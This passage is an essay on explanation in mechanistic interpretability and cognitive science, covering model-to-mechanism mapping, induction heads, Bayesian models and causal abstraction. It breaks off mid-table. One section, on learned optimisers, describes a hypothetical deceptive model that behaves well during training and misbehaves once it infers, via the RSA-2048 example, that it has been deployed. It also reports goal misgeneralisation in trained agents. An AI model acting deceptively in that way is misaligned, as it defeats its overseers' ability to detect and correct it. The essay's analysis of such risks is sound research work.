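If functional accounts are sketches, mechanists need a test for when a model has become an explanation. Kaplan and Craver proposed one in 2011, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. It includes Kaplan's demand that variables correspond to components, which Egan rejects. The full version, which *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes, also covers the mechanism's activities, properties and organisational features, and requires the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between components. A model that only relates inputs to outputs fails the test. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) follows Craver in calling such models "phenomenal" and notes that they can still describe and predict well.

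The account "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is phenomenal for both exclusive-or networks. The account "It adds the inputs and subtracts twice any excess over 1" passes the test for Network A, because h1 is the sum, h2 is the excess, and the output weights combine them as described. It fails for Network B, which has no unit for either quantity.

Few models of a brain could meet such a strict standard. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a looser one, which they call 3M++. They were answering critics who doubted that artificial neural networks could explain anything about the brain, even when the networks matched animals at recognising objects. 3M++ requires a level of description that is abstract but detailed enough to be "runnable". It also requires researchers to map the model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's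 brain onto another's. No neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in the next, so it would be unreasonable to demand exact counterparts from a model. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* gives the example of a deep convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, that models the pathway primates use to recognise objects.

Cao and Yamins use an artificial network to explain a brain. Their criteria suggest a similar standard for explaining the network itself. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data seldom match unit for unit either, so an account of one might reasonably fit the other only as closely as the two networks fit each other. It is also useful to require that an account be runnable. "The model plays a character" is not runnable until someone says how the character and the prompt together determine the next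 word. But this requirement isn't enough by itself. A one-line program can compute exclusive-or without resembling either network, and the mapping has to exclude it.

Even a good mapping leaves some choice in how to describe a part. On binary inputs, h2 in Network A equals the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, and it also indicates whether both inputs are 1. Both descriptions map onto the unit equally well. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar but more general objection, arguing that 3M constrains computational descriptions without showing that the computation belongs to the mechanism independently of anyone's interpretation.

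### How much structure an explanation needs

Mechanists also have to say how much structural detail they require an explanation to include. The philosopher Sabrina Haimovici raised this problem in 2013 for mechanistic theories of computation. Computations are multiply realisable, so a description of one omits nearly everything about the material. If a good explanation must include this detail, computational explanations are always incomplete, but adding it means the explanation no longer covers other machines that carry out the same computation.

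Piccinini replied in *Physical Computation* (2015) that a mechanistic explanation needs only the structure relevant at its own level. For a computation, this means the parts must be able to vary in the right ways. A digital computer, for example, needs parts with reliably distinguishable states, whether these are voltages or something else.

This answer may concede too much. Saying that a laptop has a processor already implies that something in it can do what a processor does, even if that something is spread over several chips. If a constraint this weak counts as structure, then every functional analysis describes structure and none of them is a sketch, so the mechanistic view no longer differs from the functional one.

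One solution is to separate the question of how a machine computes a sum from the question of how its parts implement that computation. An answer to the first can describe registers and rules, and it holds whether the machine uses valves or transistors. An answer to the second has to describe the machine's particular parts. A theory of computing machines has to answer both questions, but omitting the transistors doesn't make an answer to the first defective.

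The distinction applies to neural networks, but the boundary between function and mechanism falls in a different place. A circuit in a language model is independent of the chip it runs on, so by the standards of the debate about computation it is a functional description. Interpretability researchers call it a mechanism because it specifies which units and heads perform which steps. The functional account of verb agreement implies only that something, whether one neuron or a pattern across thousands, must carry the subject's number. That constraint is weak, but it can be tested, because an experimenter could search for any such pattern and fail to find one.

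### What interpretability researchers ask for

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states the mechanistic position for neural networks most explicitly. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the network, not the larger system around it, which may call tools or combine several models. "Ontic" means that it refers only to things that exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk, gives causal steps but fails this requirement because there is no aether. "Causal-mechanistic" means that the explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps. This requirement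 also excludes explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, so it would probably exclude Chirimuuta's account of why neurons normalise their responses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still expect some explanations outside their definition to be useful in practice.

They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. On binary inputs, the description of Network A as adding and then subtracting is behaviourally faithful to both exclusive-or networks, but explanatorily faithful only to A.

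One explanation always matches the activations perfectly, which is a complete trace of the computation. For Network A on (1, 1), the trace is short:

h1 = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2, h2 = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, y = 2 − 2 × 1 = 0

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but that traces are not usually good explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating. A trace of a large language model would contain billions of multiplications for a single token and would not show how the model handles the next prompt. The trace is also close to the complete answer that Rumana's non-contrastive question requires. A computer can record all the facts needed for such an answer about a neural network, which no one could do for a brain, but the resulting record is of little use to anybody.

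More mechanistic detail therefore does not always make an explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are compact and that refer to the features a network learned in training. But researchers identify a feature partly by what it responds to and what it affects, so a good mechanistic explanation needs functional descriptions of its parts. Piccinini and Craver say that a functional analysis without parts is incomplete, and a list of parts and activations without functions seems incomplete too.

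Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for looking inside networks partly because behavioural explanations are unreliable out of distribution, on inputs unlike those anyone has tested. No one can check every input, so a behavioural explanation either leaves out large regions of the input space or covers them with broad generalisations. They regard relying on such explanations as too risky when a lot depends on the answer, especially if a system might be misleading its users.

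Mechanistic explanations can fail out of distribution too. In Network A, the statement "h2 is active only when both inputs are 1" is true for every binary input, as an experimenter could confirm, but it is false at (2, 0), where h2 is also active. The faithfulness of an explanation is therefore also relative to a set of inputs. Looking inside the network does provide the formula for h2, from which anyone can calculate its value at (2, 0) without running the network. A large model has formulas too, but researchers usually describe its features from examples of when they are active, and such descriptions can fail in the same way.

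There is also some doubt about what would count as finding the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. They argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing real. This is a reason to expect some structure, but a weaker reason to expect that only one description fits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features current tools extract are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of "mechanistic description", although the theory of causal abstraction offers one.

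### Defining a learned optimiser

The choice between function and mechanism also affects how researchers define their terms. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) were concerned that training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They used the term "mesa-optimiser" for an optimiser that arises through training.

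This definition makes optimisation a matter of internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Hubinger and colleagues allow that any system has a "behavioural objective", the goal an observer would infer from its actions, but this can be trivial, since even a brick perfectly achieves the objective of doing whatever a brick does.

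Evan Hubinger told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the definition came from wanting to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimiser. Many networks perform equally well in training, and which one results depends on the training method's biases, such as a bias towards simple solutions. To judge whether those biases favour optimisers, a researcher has to know what an optimiser looks like inside. Filan objected that training selects mainly on behaviour, and that people know much more about how networks behave than about their internals. Hubinger agreed, but answered that researchers cannot use behaviour in training to tell apart networks that will act differently later.

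His example is a network that learns to solve mazes with a green arrow at the exit. It might learn to go to the exit or to the arrow, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. If someone then puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze, a network that learned to follow arrows will go to the wrong place.

The example supports looking at more than training behaviour, but it doesn't show that the definition should require search. A network could be heading for either the arrow or the exit, whether it searches through routes or relies on simple rules of thumb. The important difference is which one it heads for, and an experimenter can find that out by moving the arrow.

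Hubinger has a stronger case when nobody can run the test. He cites an example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about RSA-2048, a number that no one had factorised into its two large primes. A deceptive model might behave well until it saw the factors, then misbehave because it assumed that its trainers could not have produced them and that it had therefore left training. The trainers could not test the model on factors they did not have, but they might find the deception by examining its internals.

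Critics say the definition is too narrow. Presumably no part of the human brain explicitly encodes an objective function for the rest of the brain to maximise, so humans would not count as optimisers, even though Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example. On AXRP, Hubinger replied that people clearly search through plans at least some of the time, and may use search to choose the habits they follow the rest of the time. But he called humans "relatively non-central" cases.

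The definition may also exclude artificial systems that have the problem it was meant to capture. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained in a game that rewarded opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. Such a small network probably doesn't perform any explicit search, but the failure is the same either way. Some critics have therefore proposed a term for the behaviour, such as "malign generalisation", which applies whenever a system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

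Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. In the interview, Hubinger added that researchers had no way to check whether existing models met the definition. He guessed that OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, had no coherent internal objective and relied mostly on heuristics, although it behaved as if it wanted to win.

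Filan also asked about a program in which a variable called "my_utility" stands for the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" finds the minimum, so the program takes the shortest path. Hubinger said that its real objective is the reverse of what the names suggest. Someone looking inside a system for its objective therefore has to establish what each part does and can't rely on its label. The same applies to the labels researchers give to features in a language model.

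### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers use both kinds of definition for the term "induction head". If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head helps the model predict B.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) studied whether induction heads explain learning from examples in the prompt. It defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends from a repeated token to the token that followed it the first time, and if it raises the probability of the token it attends to.

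The earlier *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021) also explains how the head does this. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and draws most on the positions where the two match. In the main version of the mechanism, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of B records that it was preceded by A. When A appears again, the induction head's query for A matches that key, and the head copies B. This is called K-composition because the earlier head contributes to the key, whereas in Q-composition it contributes to the query.

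The behavioural definition is much easier to apply. A program can score every head in a large model, and the scores remain correct even if researchers are mistaken about how the heads work. The mechanistic definition supports more predictions. If a head works by K-composition, disabling the earlier head should stop the later one from finding B, and researchers can predict how the later head will respond to some other kinds of text. A high score alone doesn't support these predictions. Heads that score well often do other things too, even in very small models. In one four-layer model, a head that behaves as an induction head also acts roughly like the head that records the previous token.

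The behavioural definition gives a functional account of a head and leaves open how the head works. But saying that a particular head in a particular layer copies repeated tokens is also a mechanistic claim about the model, because it identifies the part responsible. An explanation can therefore supply the mechanism needed to answer one question and still be only a sketch of an answer to the next.

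Confusing the two definitions makes a model seem better understood than it is. Elhage and colleagues worked out K-composition in a model with just two attention-only layers. A researcher who finds high-scoring heads in a much larger model and cites that work as the explanation is claiming to know how those heads find the token to copy, but the scores show only that they find it. To support the claim, the researcher would have to identify the earlier heads and show that the copying depends on them.

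## The case for offering one candidate mechanism beside the account

A researcher who has only found high-scoring induction heads in a large model can still suggest K-composition as a candidate realisation, meaning one way the heads might work. Whether this improves on the functional account alone depends on what people can do with a mechanism that may be wrong.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

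A how-possibly explanation describes one way something could come about, and a how-actually explanation describes the way it did. The philosopher William Dray drew attention to how-possibly explanations in a 1957 book about history. Carl Craver later described a range between the two, in which a proposed mechanism becomes more plausible as it satisfies more known constraints.

Suppose an observer has a sealed network that gives the right answers for exclusive-or on the four binary inputs. Network A is a how-possibly explanation of the sealed network's behaviour. If the sealed network is a copy of Network B, Network A is the wrong explanation, but it is still proof that a network with two hidden units can compute the function.

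The proof is useful because a single unit can't compute exclusive-or. If the output were ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2 + b), an output of 0 on (0, 0) would require b to be 0 or less. Outputs of 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) would require w1 + b = 1 and w2 + b = 1. The sum on (1, 1) would then be w1 + w2 + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, whereas exclusive-or requires 0. Someone who knew only this result might doubt that such units could compute exclusive-or at all, but Network A shows that they can.

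A candidate also yields predictions that the account doesn't make. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" implies nothing about (2, 0), but Network A gives 0 there. An observer who tries (2, 0) on the sealed network and gets 2 has refuted the candidate but not the account. An observer who can open the network can also use the candidate to decide where to intervene. Some unit should be active only on (1, 1), and holding it at 0 should change the output there from 0 to 2.

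Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a large network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict. They discovered these neurons rather than proposing them as a candidate mechanism, but even a conjecture that CLIP uses the same neurons for pictures and written words would have given someone a reason to try the label, which the functional account "CLIP recognises objects" does not.

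### What a construction adds

The gain from proving that a function is achievable depends on how much anyone doubted it. Let A be the account and R the claim that a network of this kind could realise it. If the account is true, the network does realise it, so R is true as well. It follows that

P(A | R) = P(A) / P(R)

Suppose the account has a probability of 0.3, and R, the claim that such a network could realise it at all, has a probability of 0.6. A valid construction is an explicit set of weights that carries out the function in a network of that kind. It establishes R and so raises the account's probability to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Any valid construction does this, however little it resembles the trained network, because R requires only that some realisation exists. These probabilities, and those given below for accounts and candidates, are illustrative.

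The gain is much smaller if nobody seriously doubted R. With P(R) at 0.95, the same construction raises the account's probability only from 0.3 to about 0.32. Constructions are therefore most useful when they work within a limit, such as a small number of layers, that seemed to rule the function out.

Constructing weights that compute a function shows that a network can express it, but not that training finds those weights. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) makes the same distinction for grammar, arguing that neural networks can in principle implement rich grammatical systems, but whether a particular network does so is an empirical question. It cites a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. English speakers do this using sentence structure, but the networks learned a rule based on word order.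 Ahuja and colleagues later trained models on the same dataset with a different objective, and these learned the structural rule.

What a network learns depends on its training objective as well as on what its weights can express. Gradient descent carried out by the network's own weights is one candidate for how language models learn from examples in a prompt, but the existence of weights that can do this does not show that training produces them.

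### What a refuted candidate costs

Suppose the functional account has a probability of 0.8, and the candidate mechanism has a probability of 0.3 if the account is true. The probability that both are true is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. An author who asserts both as a single claim is therefore probably wrong, even though the account alone is probably true.

Refuting the candidate does much less damage to the account:

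P(A | not C) = (P(A) − P(C)) / (1 − P(C)) = (0.8 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.74

Refuting the candidate lowers the account's probability much more if the candidate seems to be nearly the only option. If the candidate has a probability of 0.9 given the account, the pair has a probability of 0.72, and refuting the candidate lowers the account's probability from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29.

| Probability of the candidate, given the account | Probability of the pair | Account after the candidate is refuted |
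|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

An author who offers a candidate should therefore say how many other mechanisms would fit the account equally well. If the author sees the candidate as one of several but readers think it is the only serious option, they will abandon the account if the candidate is refuted, even though the account is probably still true.

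The calculation also holds only if the candidate mechanism entails the account. Many candidates carry out the function only approximately, so evidence for one of them may count against the account as first stated. This has happened with Bayesian models of human thought.

### Bayesian models and particle filters

A Bayesian model of cognition calculates what an ideal reasoner would conclude from a prior and some evidence, and psychologists compare the result with what people say or do. Harkness and Keshava point out in *Moving from the What to the How and Where* that such models can predict behaviour very accurately but don't specify which processes produce it.

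In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to this neglect of processes. They complained that much Bayesian research tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, and compared it with behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside. Love argued again in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015) that a theorist who considers only the environment and the best response to it ignores evidence from physiology, brain imaging, reaction times and much of child development. He added that when a rational model fails, the theorist can revise its assumptions about the environment or the person's goal until it fits.

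A more recent dispute shows how much freedom this can leave. According to surprisal theory, a word is harder to process the less predictable it is. The theory measures this by the word's surprisal, −log Q, where Q is the probability of the word in its context. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that some choice of Q will fit any results whatever. Take any set of difficulties D for the words that could come next, and define

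Q(word) = exp(−D(word)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then −log Q(word) = D(word) + log Z, so difficulty equals surprisal minus a constant for that context. The theory has content only if something other than the reading data determines Q.

The paper considers the defence that surprisal theory was always a computational-level theory, so how Q is grounded in the mind is an algorithmic detail. This defence does not remove the difficulty, because the construction concerns the function itself and assumes no algorithm. The theory would therefore be empty at the computational level too.

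Jones and Love (2011) contrasted a "Bayesian Fundamentalism" that neglects mechanism with a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines rational and mechanistic considerations in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, their response to commentators. Some Bayesian researchers protested that nobody was a fundamentalist and that they were already studying algorithms. Rational process models, which approximate Bayesian inference with limited memory and computation, are a good example of that work.

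One such procedure is the particle filter, which keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles, instead of a probability for every hypothesis as exact Bayesian inference does. After each observation, it draws a new set of particles from the old one, favouring the hypotheses that made the observation more likely.

Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it twice, getting one head and one tail. Exact updating multiplies the probabilities of the two results. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, the two coins end up equally likely to have been picked, whichever result came first.

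A learner with two particles starts with one on each coin. If the first toss is a head, each new particle lands on the heads-biased coin with probability 0.9, so both land there with probability 0.81. In that case the learner has no particle left on the other coin, and a tail on the second toss cannot bring one back. With probability 0.18 the particles split between the coins, and after the tail the average share on the heads-biased coin is 0.1. The average share over many learners is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.83.

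| Results of the tosses | Exact probability of the heads-biased coin | Average share of two particles on that coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then tails | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The order in which people see evidence affects their judgements. Abbott and Griffiths observe in *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects* that most Bayesian models produce no such effects, while approximations to Bayesian inference produce effects that seem consistent with human behaviour. The exact account for the two coins rules out an order effect, so if people turn out to use particle filters, the candidate mechanism fills a gap in the account and also requires changing it to "people approximate Bayesian inference".

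Daw and Courville, in *The pigeon as particle filter*, apply the idea to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Averaged over many animals, learning is smooth, as Bayesian models imply, but individual animals learn suddenly and their predictions never settle. The coin example shows the same difference between the average and the individual. After one head, the average share of particles on the heads-biased coin is 0.9, exactly the Bayesian answer, but each learner has only two particles, so its own share must be 0, 0.5 or 1. A psychologist who looked only at averages would find a perfect match with exact inference and wrongly conclude that each learner was performing it.

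In *Rational approximations to rational models* (2010), Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro applied particle filters to several existing datasets on how people sort things into categories, and reported that a filter with a single particle described people's inferences well. This supports the particle filter as a candidate mechanism, but a single particle is a very rough approximation, so the result also weakens the claim that people reason as an ideal Bayesian would.

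Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose testing a different candidate mechanism, in which the mind applies Bayes' rule itself as a step in its algorithm. Certain models that rely on sampling would not count. When people judge whether a briefly flashed image belongs to category A or B, an explicit-Bayes model calculates the probability of each category from the prior and the evidence, while a rival model checks whether the evidence is stronger than some threshold. The two can give the same answers. To separate them, Xue and Rahnev suggest asking people to judge the tilt of striped patterns under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, for a total of 64 conditions.

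In studies of people's confidence in what they have seen, several comparisons have already favoured models that don't use Bayes' rule, though Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary. They add that even repeated failures in many areas would not refute Bayesian models at the computational level. Psychologists could keep the functional account without the proposed mechanism, but they would have to interpret the models as descriptions of ideal or abstract reasoning, and could no longer assume that the mind contains the priors and calculations the models mention.

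### Starting from the algorithm

Love thinks that rational process models are wrong to start from a computational account, because if that account has too few constraints, an approximation to it does too. In these models, people's mistakes come from limited capacity, yet on some tasks extra capacity does not help and can even make performance worse. Love also doubts that changing the number of particles, which adjusts a model in only one way, could capture all the differences between children, older people and patients with brain damage. He recommends starting with an algorithm, then comparing it with both rational accounts and brain data.

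His main example is SUSTAIN, a model in which people learn categories by grouping similar items into clusters. Volunteers in a brain scanner learned categories that followed a rule with some exceptions. Davis, Love and Preston fitted SUSTAIN to the volunteers' choices and calculated how strongly the model recognised the item on each trial and how large its error was when feedback arrived. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, correlated with both. A standard analysis for regions more active for exceptions than for other items found nothing significant.

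The candidate mechanism was useful here because it specified quantities that the researchers would otherwise have had no reason to look for. A correlation does not show that the region computes these quantities, and Love calls such results suggestive. In an artificial network, researchers could also intervene on them.

Love's other example involves two candidates. In exemplar models, people classify a new item by comparing it with individual members of the category they remember, while in prototype models they compare it with an abstract summary of the category. Both fitted people's choices in a classic experiment very well, and psychologists had argued about them for decades. Mack, Preston and Love compared changes in each model's internal state with changes in brain activity, and found a closer match for the exemplar model.

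This comparison supports offering candidate mechanisms, but it also suggests that one may be too few. Researchers who had only the exemplar model could have counted its good fit to people's choices as a success, even though the prototype model fitted those choices too.

### How a candidate misleads

Readers may mistake the example for the theory. Xue and Rahnev note that when a Bayesian model fits people's behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that people apply Bayes' rule, especially because psychologists intend most of their models to describe algorithms. If an author writes "for example, by a particle filter", later authors who cite the work may drop the words "for example".

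Researchers may also stop looking for other mechanisms once they have a candidate, because they can program and test it, while nobody may have described the alternatives yet. Each result that fits the candidate then seems to confirm it, even if an undescribed mechanism would have produced the same result. This is a risk for neural networks because several circuits can fit the behaviour of even a small one.

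The most direct mistake is to treat a match in behaviour as proof of the mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this reasoning in research that uses artificial networks to explain the brain. They reconstruct the argument as follows: if a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do; the output does correlate; therefore, the model does what humans do.

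The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin say that nobody who thought about it would accept its first premise. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what people do, its output will correlate with theirs. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring that it has rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin illustrate the mistake with two clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. A person can read the time from either clock but can't learn how one works by opening the other.

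Critics also note that researchers apply the doubtful premise, that matching behaviour proves a network works as people do, only when it helps their case. If the premise were true, mistakes that no person would make should count as evidence that the network works differently. For example, a change to a photograph of a panda, too slight for a person to see, can cause an image classifier to label the panda a gibbon. Researchers usually conclude from such mistakes that the network needs different training or an extra component.

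A match between a candidate mechanism and the observed behaviour provides some evidence for the candidate, but how much depends on how easily other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. Suppose the candidate has a prior probability of 0.2 and would certainly produce the behaviour. If its rivals would produce it with a probability of 0.7, the match raises the candidate's probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.26. If they would produce it with a probability of 0.05, the match raises the candidate's probability to about 0.83. Researchers therefore can't know how much evidence a match provides without considering what the rivals would do.

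### Do language models and people share mechanisms?

Many of these issues came up in a 2026 debate in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The main article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), describes language models as "model systems and working proofs of concept" for usage-based theories of language. On these theories, people's knowledge of a language comes from experience of its use and is graded rather than a set of all-or-nothing rules. A proof of concept is a how-possibly explanation. Here the network is the candidate mechanism that might explain human language.

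Futrell and Mahowald discuss an objection that compares neural networks with epicycles, the circles on circles with which Ptolemy described the motions of the planets. Enough epicycles can approximate any path, so their success was no evidence of how planets move. If networks can likewise approximate anything, their success with language is uninformative. In the calculation above, this would mean that P(R) was already close to 1, so learning R could barely raise the probability of any hypothesis.

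The objection has some force against weights written by hand, but language models learned theirs from text, which experts had doubted was possible. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2011 paper expressing doubt that recurrent networks could ever be much more powerful than models that predict each word from the one before it. The success of language models removed a serious doubt about what a network can learn, but it did not show that people learn in the same way.

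In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) thinks supporters of language models often miss this difference. The case for shared mechanisms relies on convergence, the idea that a hard problem forces any system that solves it towards similar methods. Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, yet sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

He gives another counterexample from computing. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it, and a program can calculate the sequence iteratively or recursively. Starting from 0 and 1, an iterative program that keeps the last two numbers needs 29 additions to reach the thirtieth. A simple recursive program, which recalculates both earlier numbers each time, needs more than 1.3 million. The two programs give identical answers, though in this case their running times would distinguish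 them.

Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything people have written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect those brains to work like ours. Medical researchers, by contrast, use ferrets to study influenza because they already know that ferrets and people have similar lungs. He accepts that language models are useful for tasks such as estimating how predictable a word is, but such tasks don't require the model to resemble a mind.

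In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) raise a similar objection about reading. People take longer over unexpected words, and probabilities from language models predict these delays well. In a language model such effects come only from probabilistic inference, but in people they may have other causes. The probabilities also poorly capture some finer details of human reading, such as how people respond when a sentence reverses who did what to whom. Nair and Phillips want models of the steps people take to process a sentence, with predictability as one ingredient.

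In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald agree that convergence may not occur and that researchers should say which level of explanation they mean. They expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because they think people process sounds, grammar and meaning together, and partly because researchers have found parallels between the representations in networks and those that linguists propose. They also reverse his example, arguing that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal about catching prey if sharks with easily examined brains became available to them, even though dolphins catch prey differently.

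That is a good reason to study language models as a source of candidate mechanisms. It does not support the stronger claim that people and language models share a mechanism, because we could learn from the sharks even if they shared none with dolphins. Nair, Resnik and two colleagues have already built a rival model of human reading. It is based on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain continually predicts its input and passes on the errors. According to Nair and Phillips, it predicts data from ordinary reading about as well as language models of similar size, so a good fit to those data cannot show which kind of model is closer to what readers do.

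## When does a network count as realising an account?

Network A realises the account "add the inputs and subtract twice any excess over 1" because one of its units holds the sum and another holds the excess. In a language model, a quantity may involve thousands of units, so a researcher who claims the model computes it also has to supply a rule for reading it off the activations. If there are no limits on the rule, almost every network realises almost every account, and finding a realisation gives us no information about the network.

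### Swapping one quantity between two runs

To make precise the claim that a network realises an account, researchers usually use the theory of causal abstraction, which treats both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one of these rules, usually with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules unchanged. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects.

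Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the account, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates i into an intervention on the account, and τ translates the state of the network into values of the account's variables. For the network to realise the account, intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same values as running the account under the translated intervention.

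Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the account is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. An experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but sets the state aligned with S to the value it had on (4, 5, 6). If the account is right, the output should become 9 + 3 = 12.

An interchange intervention sets part of a network to the value it takes on a different input. The input being processed is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement value is the source. The operation is the same as activation patching, but here the account predicts the exact output.

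One swap is weak evidence, because the output would also be 12 (11 + 1) if the state held b + c. A source of (10, 0, 0) separates the two possibilities, because the output should be 10 + 3 = 13 if the state holds a + b and 0 + 1 = 1 if it holds b + c. Experimenters therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the account's. When there are two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

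### Searching for the alignment

The simplest way to align an account with a network is to assign each of the account's variables its own set of units, with no overlap between sets. An account that passes the test under such an alignment is a constructive abstraction of the network. The general condition is weaker because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, it establishes that the account and the network agree under interventions, but not where the network represents each variable.

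A variable may need more than one unit. In Network B, the two hidden units are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so together they carry the variable "the inputs are the same". Their values are 1 and 0 on the input (1, 0), and 0 and 1 on (0, 1). The inputs differ in both cases, but replacing only the first unit's value with that from the other run gives 0 and 0, which is the state for equal inputs. An experimenter therefore has to swap both units to swap this variable.

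Trained networks are seldom even this tidy. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has two hidden units, p and q:

p = 0.6S + 0.8c, q = 0.8S − 0.6c, output = 1.4p + 0.2q

The output is always S + c. Neither unit holds S on its own, but 0.6p + 0.8q equals S and 0.8p − 0.6q equals c. To swap S, the experimenter calculates both combinations for the base input, changes the first from 3 to 9, leaves the second at 3, and converts back to p and q.

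| Replaced by its value from (4, 5, 6) | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| p | 10.2 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| q | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.6p + 0.8q | 7.8 | 5.4 | 12 |

The two combinations form an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the same activations in new coordinates. This map is linear and preserves distances, as a rotation does.

For a trained network, nobody knows the right coefficients in advance. Distributed alignment search finds them by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the account's predictions, while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the method as localising a variable to a low-rank subspace, meaning a few of the many directions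 in a layer's activations.

An early success involved a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The participant sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues found in 2024 that a trained network implements this algorithm. They could not align the algorithm's variables with sets of units, but they could align them with directions in the network's activation space after a rotation.

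### What an unrestricted map can do

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. The proof covers interventions that use only values some input can produce, which are the interventions researchers use in practice.

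| Assumption | How plausible it is for language models |
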